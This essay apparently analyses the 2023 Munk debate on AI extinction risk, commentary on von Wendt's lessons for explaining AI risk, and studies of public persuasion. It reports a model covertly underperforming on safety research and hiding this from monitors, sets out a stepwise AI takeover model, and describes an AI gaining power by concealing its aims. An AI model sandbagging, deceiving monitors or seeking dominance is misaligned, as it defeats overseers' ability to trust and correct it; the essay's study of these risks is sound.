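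The bet runs until June 2028, and LeCun looks likely to lose it. Large language models are still the leading AI systems, and they have improved at the reasoning and planning he thought they lacked. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun still considered them a dead end in July 2026 and had left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models". These systems learn to predict how their surroundings behave.

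LeCun's argument about safety also depends on this bet. He told Griffiths that language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would stay unsafe if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence. He was not worried, because he thought that scaling wouldn't achieve this and that people would abandon language models. If language models reach human level first, his premises imply that the result will be dangerous.

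He sounded milder about them in Seoul, where he said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This doesn't quite contradict his earlier view, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison could still misbehave when it acts on its own. But he no longer seems to draw the alarming conclusion, and told Forlini he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Bengio was still warning of "huge dangers" in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

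### Old fears and present harms

Mitchell also argued that people had always been afraid of new technology. Von Wendt dismissed this as a heuristic, like expecting the sun to rise in the east because it always has. He thought that heuristics were unreliable in unusual times and that some fears, such as the fear of nuclear war, were justified.

The EA Forum sceptic replied that Tegmark had also used a heuristic when he described how weapons had become deadlier, from sticks to bombs. The sceptic preferred to treat both heuristics as weak evidence and ask how weak they were. That seems right, and past false alarms should make people somewhat less worried about the next alarm. But they are weaker evidence about extinction than about smaller disasters, because nobody would be alive to observe a technology that had killed everyone.

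Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that the motion is false. Byrnes wrote that if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, it would deserve attention even if that left somewhat less for other serious problems. A LessWrong commenter compared her argument to complaining about the glare from a comet while others are warning that it will hit the Earth. Another commenter thought this reply missed why people make the argument, which is that they have been warning about harms to real people for years, and hearing that AI might kill everybody doesn't show them that anyone has listened.

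In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts people, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Mitchell's claim. It is weaker evidence on whether politicians and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem for the other.

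### Understanding what people want

Mitchell's most interesting objection was that a superintelligence would understand what people really meant. She had made the same argument against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in the podcast debate *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021). A LessWrong post, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, describes the exchange. Mitchell argued that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superintelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that it was very hard to write down what people mean by "good".

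The post suggests that Russell and Mitchell used "intelligent" in two senses. Russell meant the ability to steer the future towards many different goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful. On her definition, a powerful machine that ruined the world would not count as intelligent, but the world would still be ruined. They needed to discuss whether someone could build a machine that had Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's.

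The standard reply is that a machine may know what people want without being motivated to act on it. Von Wendt's example was contraception, which people use even though they know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce. Byrnes made the point with high-functioning sociopaths, who know that murder is wrong but do not find this motivating. The pro side may not have missed the chance to make this reply, since Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, suggests that somebody made it on stage.

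The reply refutes the claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour but, as another LessWrong commenter pointed out, it does not show that a machine that understands people will fail to care about them.

### How much the orthogonality thesis proves

This reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, which von Wendt called obviously true. A LessWrong commenter who said their views were closest to LeCun's agreed that it was true but thought it proved very little, because showing that something is possible gives people hardly any reason to think it likely. Even if a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals, the commenter argued, developers may find it easy to give AI good ones and never have a serious problem.

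The commenter thought the argument about instrumental goals had the same weakness. Even if a superintelligence with random desires is more likely than chance to choose actions that keep its options open, with a billion possible actions that only means each such action has a probability above one in a billion. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. A superintelligence that wants to keep its options open also need not want people gone, since a world with other agents in it may offer more choices.

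One could argue that disaster is likely by assuming that developers pick a mind at random from all possible minds, most of which would not care about people. Another commenter rejected this assumption, arguing that developers do not want to choose at random and could not if they tried.

Von Wendt conceded that the orthogonality thesis alone implies nothing about existential risk. He was using it to rebut the claim that intelligence brings good values, and the first commenter agreed that it rebuts that claim well. To argue that disaster was likely, he quoted Russell's warning that when a system's objective omits something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme. He also argued that humans can survive in very few possible worlds, so developers have to aim precisely. He compared this to landing a rocket on Mars with the ancient Romans' knowledge of gravity and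 planetary motion.

Russell's warning is the kind of premise the argument needs, because it concerns how people build AI rather than what minds could exist. But it applies most clearly to a fixed, written objective. Language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing and feedback, so we have to find out by experiment how often their goals go badly wrong. The rocket comparison assumes that nobody can correct the course on the way, which LeCun denies.

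A takeover by a misaligned AI needs roughly four things to happen. Someone has to build a superhuman system that pursues long-term goals, those goals have to differ in important ways from what people want, people have to fail to correct this in time, and the system has to be able to overpower them. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, which is also the commenter's highest estimate of existential risk from AI. Von Wendt thought the risk was certainly above 1%. The orthogonality thesis shows only that the second step is possible, so we can't use it to decide whose estimate is closer.

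Experiments on how well trained values carry over to new situations are more useful here, and so far the results are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a quite different test to about zero, which is encouraging for LeCun. But training them directly on cases like those in the test did not improve their behaviour in separate audits. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

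*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could do what people asked but quietly did less. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as research into AI capabilities, but only about 10% in matching tasks presented as safety research. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, so the model was not simply indifferent to right and wrong. Yet it hid its reluctance instead of refusing openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This makes the second and third steps look more plausible than LeCun suggests, though it is little evidence of whether an AI could overpower people.

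## The lessons for explaining AI risk to the public

At the end of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt listed five lessons for his own work and asked for comments:

1. Explaining AI safety to the public matters even more than he had thought, if only because it would strengthen the arguments of researchers in debates like this one.
2. Logical arguments are not enough. Debaters also have to address the other side's heuristics and show why they mislead.
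3. Debaters should set out a framework at the start and keep referring back to it.
4. A side should include differing opinions, even somewhat extreme ones, because these make its moderates more persuasive. Bengio might have done better with someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.
5. Debaters should be polite and respectful.

When an EA Forum commenter said von Wendt was too hasty in basing a strategy on a change of a few points in the audience vote, he replied that this might well be true. But his lessons could be right even if the vote is no evidence for them, and researchers have since run experiments relevant to several of them.

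### Explaining the danger in advance

Von Wendt believed in the first lesson before the debate. Some EA Forum users had advised against publicising the dangers of AGI, partly because it might encourage more people to build it. Von Wendt strongly disagreed. He thought anyone able to build it was already trying, so warnings would do little harm and might make reckless work on AI seem less admirable. He added that he might be heavily biased, because he was about to publish a novel on the subject.

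An event at Harvard in March 2026 came fairly close to a test. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

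However, Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, the audience had chosen to come, and nobody on stage was trying to win them over to the other side.

People who already knew the subject moved less. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is awkward because, as von Wendt argued in support of his first lesson, if explaining AI risk works, more people will agree with the pro side before a debate starts. That is good for public concern but makes a debate scored by the swing in opinion harder to win.

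Written warnings also change opinions, though usually not by much. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Among people who read a frightening article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest score on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% in the control group. A hopeful article about ways to reduce the risk alarmed people less but raised support for regulation at least as much.

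In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans several pages of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the Toronto motion.

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a 2024 LessWrong post, Katja Grace describes an informal survey she ran with Nathan Young. In the main round, 500 people each read one argument. About 20% then raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports an apparently much bigger effect, with a single media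 item raising the estimates of 26% to 64% of the people who saw it. But that study treated a lower estimate the same as no change. Counted that way, Grace and Young's survey would show a 20% success rate and leave out the 15% who lowered their estimates.

Most people already say they are worried. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a poll in which 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed, but also a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% did. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, but people still ranked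 AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Like the 67% in Toronto, these figures suggest that the public mostly accepts the warning but doesn't see the risk as urgent.

### Answering heuristics

The second lesson relies on a distinction between heuristics and arguments that the EA Forum sceptic found too unclear to be useful. The sceptic called Tegmark's history of ever deadlier weapons a heuristic. Von Wendt answered that it would be one only if Tegmark had inferred from it that AI would be deadlier still, and he thought Tegmark might just have been preparing the audience for his real argument. The sceptic replied that both sides were extrapolating. Tegmark projected recent progress into the future, while LeCun and Mitchell pointed to easy tasks that AI still failed at and to earlier hype. Finding out who was right would require studying what AI can and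 cannot do, which nobody had done on stage because it was too technical.

Von Wendt agreed, and also accepted that some heuristics are good. If a stranger emails him offering $10 million, he assumes it is a scam without looking into it. His example of a bad heuristic came from German online comments that dismissed an open letter about AI risk as hype because Sam Altman of OpenAI had signed it. Pointing out that Bengio and Hinton had also signed it is a good rebuttal because it adds a fact the commenters ignored. Simply calling their argument a heuristic would not rebut it.

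Bringing up the other side's points can backfire, however. In the first round of Grace and Young's survey, a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When they removed the lists, estimates rose overall. O'Keefe (1999) reviewed many earlier experiments in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* and found that messages that refuted opposing points were generally more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that only mentioned them were generally less persuasive.

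Krueger wanted the pro side to rebut its opponents' arguments before they made them. He would have told the audience that machine learning researchers had debated the danger for ten years without producing a compelling counterargument. He would then have listed the objections the audience was about to hear and explained why each one failed.

Psychologists call this inoculation. Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, found that people resist an attack on their opinion better if they have already heard the attack refuted than if they have only heard arguments for their own side. This suits a side that starts with two thirds of the room, since its main task is to keep those supporters. But it is risky to claim confidently that nobody has ever produced a good objection, because the claim will sound foolish as soon as LeCun produces one the audience likes.

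Krueger also suggested explaining how little the motion required. That might have won votes, but it would have done less for von Wendt's purposes, because someone can agree that the risk is above zero and then forget about it. LeCun could also have replied that the risk from asteroids is above zero too.

Mitchell's complaint about distraction may need an answer more than her point that people have always feared technology, which is the opponents' most familiar heuristic. Rethink Priorities found that a similar objection was the most common theme among people who disagreed with the extinction statement, with 36% mentioning that other problems were more important, especially climate change. One LessWrong commenter suggested agreeing with Mitchell about present harms and then adding that small AIs cause small problems and larger AIs will cause larger ones.

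The research firm Engagious tested a message built in much the same way, as described in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Focus groups of conservatives and liberals heard first about jobs, privacy and harm to children, and then about catastrophe. In July, the script supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the future risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

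The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which directly answers one of Mitchell's heuristics. But Engagious changed several things at once and gives no figures, so the improvement may have come from the incident alone, and Bengio and Tegmark had no such incident to describe in 2023.

### The "game of dominance"

For the third lesson, von Wendt suggested that Bengio or Tegmark could have introduced orthogonality and instrumental goals at the start and returned to them whenever an opponent said that a superintelligence would have no reason to do harm. Von Wendt himself would probably have used his own framework, the "game of dominance", which he set out in a reply to a tweet by LeCun.

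The game begins whenever two or more agents have different goals. It has no rules, and the winner is the agent that gets closest to its goal. Von Wendt defines a goal as a way of ranking possible future states of the world. A predator has a goal in this sense if it stalks its prey because it expects the prey to run when alerted, but an animal that flees by reflex does not. Humans became the dominant species because they are the best at predicting the results of their actions, and so can trick or overpower other animals.

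An AI could beat humans at this game if it predicted better than they do, and it would also have advantages in speed, memory and being able to copy itself. It would not need feelings or any wish to dominate. Its easiest strategy might be to hide that it was playing, by being so useful that people gave it more and more power, much as a future dictator first wins people's trust.

A LessWrong commenter wondered whether engineers could make an AI whose overriding motive was not to dominate. Von Wendt doubted it, because he thinks dominance results from a conflict, not from a drive that someone could remove. Another commenter compared the situation to people who poison the ants in their house, even though they have no instinct to do this and probably don't enjoy it.

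The framework answers LeCun's orangutan argument well but his engineering argument poorly. The game starts only if the AI's goals conflict with people's, and LeCun expects engineers to prevent that. Von Wendt called this expectation the main flaw in LeCun's position, because LeCun had not explained how engineers would do it. But a debater who opens with the game still has to argue that the engineers will fail.

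Grace and Young's survey provides a little evidence about how the public would respond. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a second species or a competing agent, which are closer to von Wendt's game, raised them less. With 11 arguments and 500 people, only about 45 people would have read each one, so the ranking could easily change in a larger survey. The survey did not test whether it helps to keep returning to one framework during a debate.

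### Whether to describe a disaster

Von Wendt's lessons don't cover how specific the pro side should be, which readers of Byrnes's analysis argued about. One EA Forum commenter was frustrated that Bengio and Tegmark had not explained step by step how AI could cause a catastrophe. Byrnes thought this was difficult to do on a stage, and another commenter thought the problem was that opponents would find flaws in any particular scenario. That commenter asked what the alternative was, since saying that the AI "will find a way because it's really smart" convinces nobody.

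Byrnes instead made a general argument that companies are heading towards AIs that can do everything people can, including making plans and recovering when plans fail, and that nobody has a great way to check whether such AIs have people's interests at heart. He added that there may eventually be billions of them, many with robot bodies, and that extinction should at least be considered a possibility well before then. The commenter found this the most convincing version of the case, though not enough to establish a risk of extinction, and warned that stories about sudden nanomachine factories could lead people to dismiss AI safety altogether. Both of Byrnes's critics wanted to talk about catastrophes that kill 1% of people, since the public would care about those almost as much as about extinction.

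Experimental evidence mostly supports being specific. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling of several stories had an identifiable victim, killed or injured by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only hypothetical one. That scenario involves misuse, though, and an AI takeover is harder to show through one person.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last of six themes. The researchers concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms if they want people to demand regulation. This may be right for campaigners, but somebody defending the Toronto motion has to argue about existential risk.

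How compelling people find an argument is also a doubtful measure of its effect. Grace and Young included a control argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

Making a danger feel close does not guarantee agreement about what to do either. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with an AI about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. In two experiments, on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and satellite cyberattacks (894 people), this made the problem feel closer than an expert-written story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for the relevant policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither topic was AI risk. For a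 debate, the sensible compromise is probably to make Byrnes's general argument and illustrate it with one real incident, which opponents can't dismiss as invented.

### An extreme partner and good manners

Commenters objected most to the suggestion of Yudkowsky as a debater. One on the EA Forum thought he would be "a terrible choice for this kind of format" and proposed Stuart Russell, who had excellent credentials and had debated Mitchell before. Another agreed with all five lessons but distinguished extreme positions from extreme rhetoric, and expected Yudkowsky to sound like an extremist even if he took moderate positions. This commenter thought he would behave much as Mitchell had, while arguing the opposite side.

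If Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun look reasonable, that is an argument for choosing Yudkowsky, who might have made Bengio look reasonable too. Russell would have been safer but would have provided much less contrast.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this kind of contrast in two experiments with 2,772 people, on the animal rights and climate movements. A radical group increased support for a moderate one through radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not through radical aims. This counts against the fourth lesson as von Wendt put it, since he wanted a partner with extreme but well-reasoned positions. It also puts the fourth lesson in conflict with the fifth, because a partner who is extreme in substance but polite may produce little contrast. The experiments are only a rough guide,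 however, since rudeness in a debate is very different from destroying property.

The Harvard event is some evidence that the extreme position doesn't always put people off. Soares defended the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the audience moved towards him. But these people had chosen to hear about a book with that title, and he had no moderate partner who could have benefited.

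None of these experiments varied how polite a speaker was. Some of Krueger's advice would have made it harder to stay polite, as von Wendt recommended. Krueger wanted the pro side to stress how often companies act irresponsibly, citing the condemnation of Facebook over the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the criticism of Instagram over teenage girls' mental health. But a speaker can calmly bring up a company's record, which is relevant when its chief AI scientist promises that nobody will build anything unsafe. Von Wendt had no evidence that Mitchell's manner lost her any votes, and his explanation implies that it won some for LeCun.
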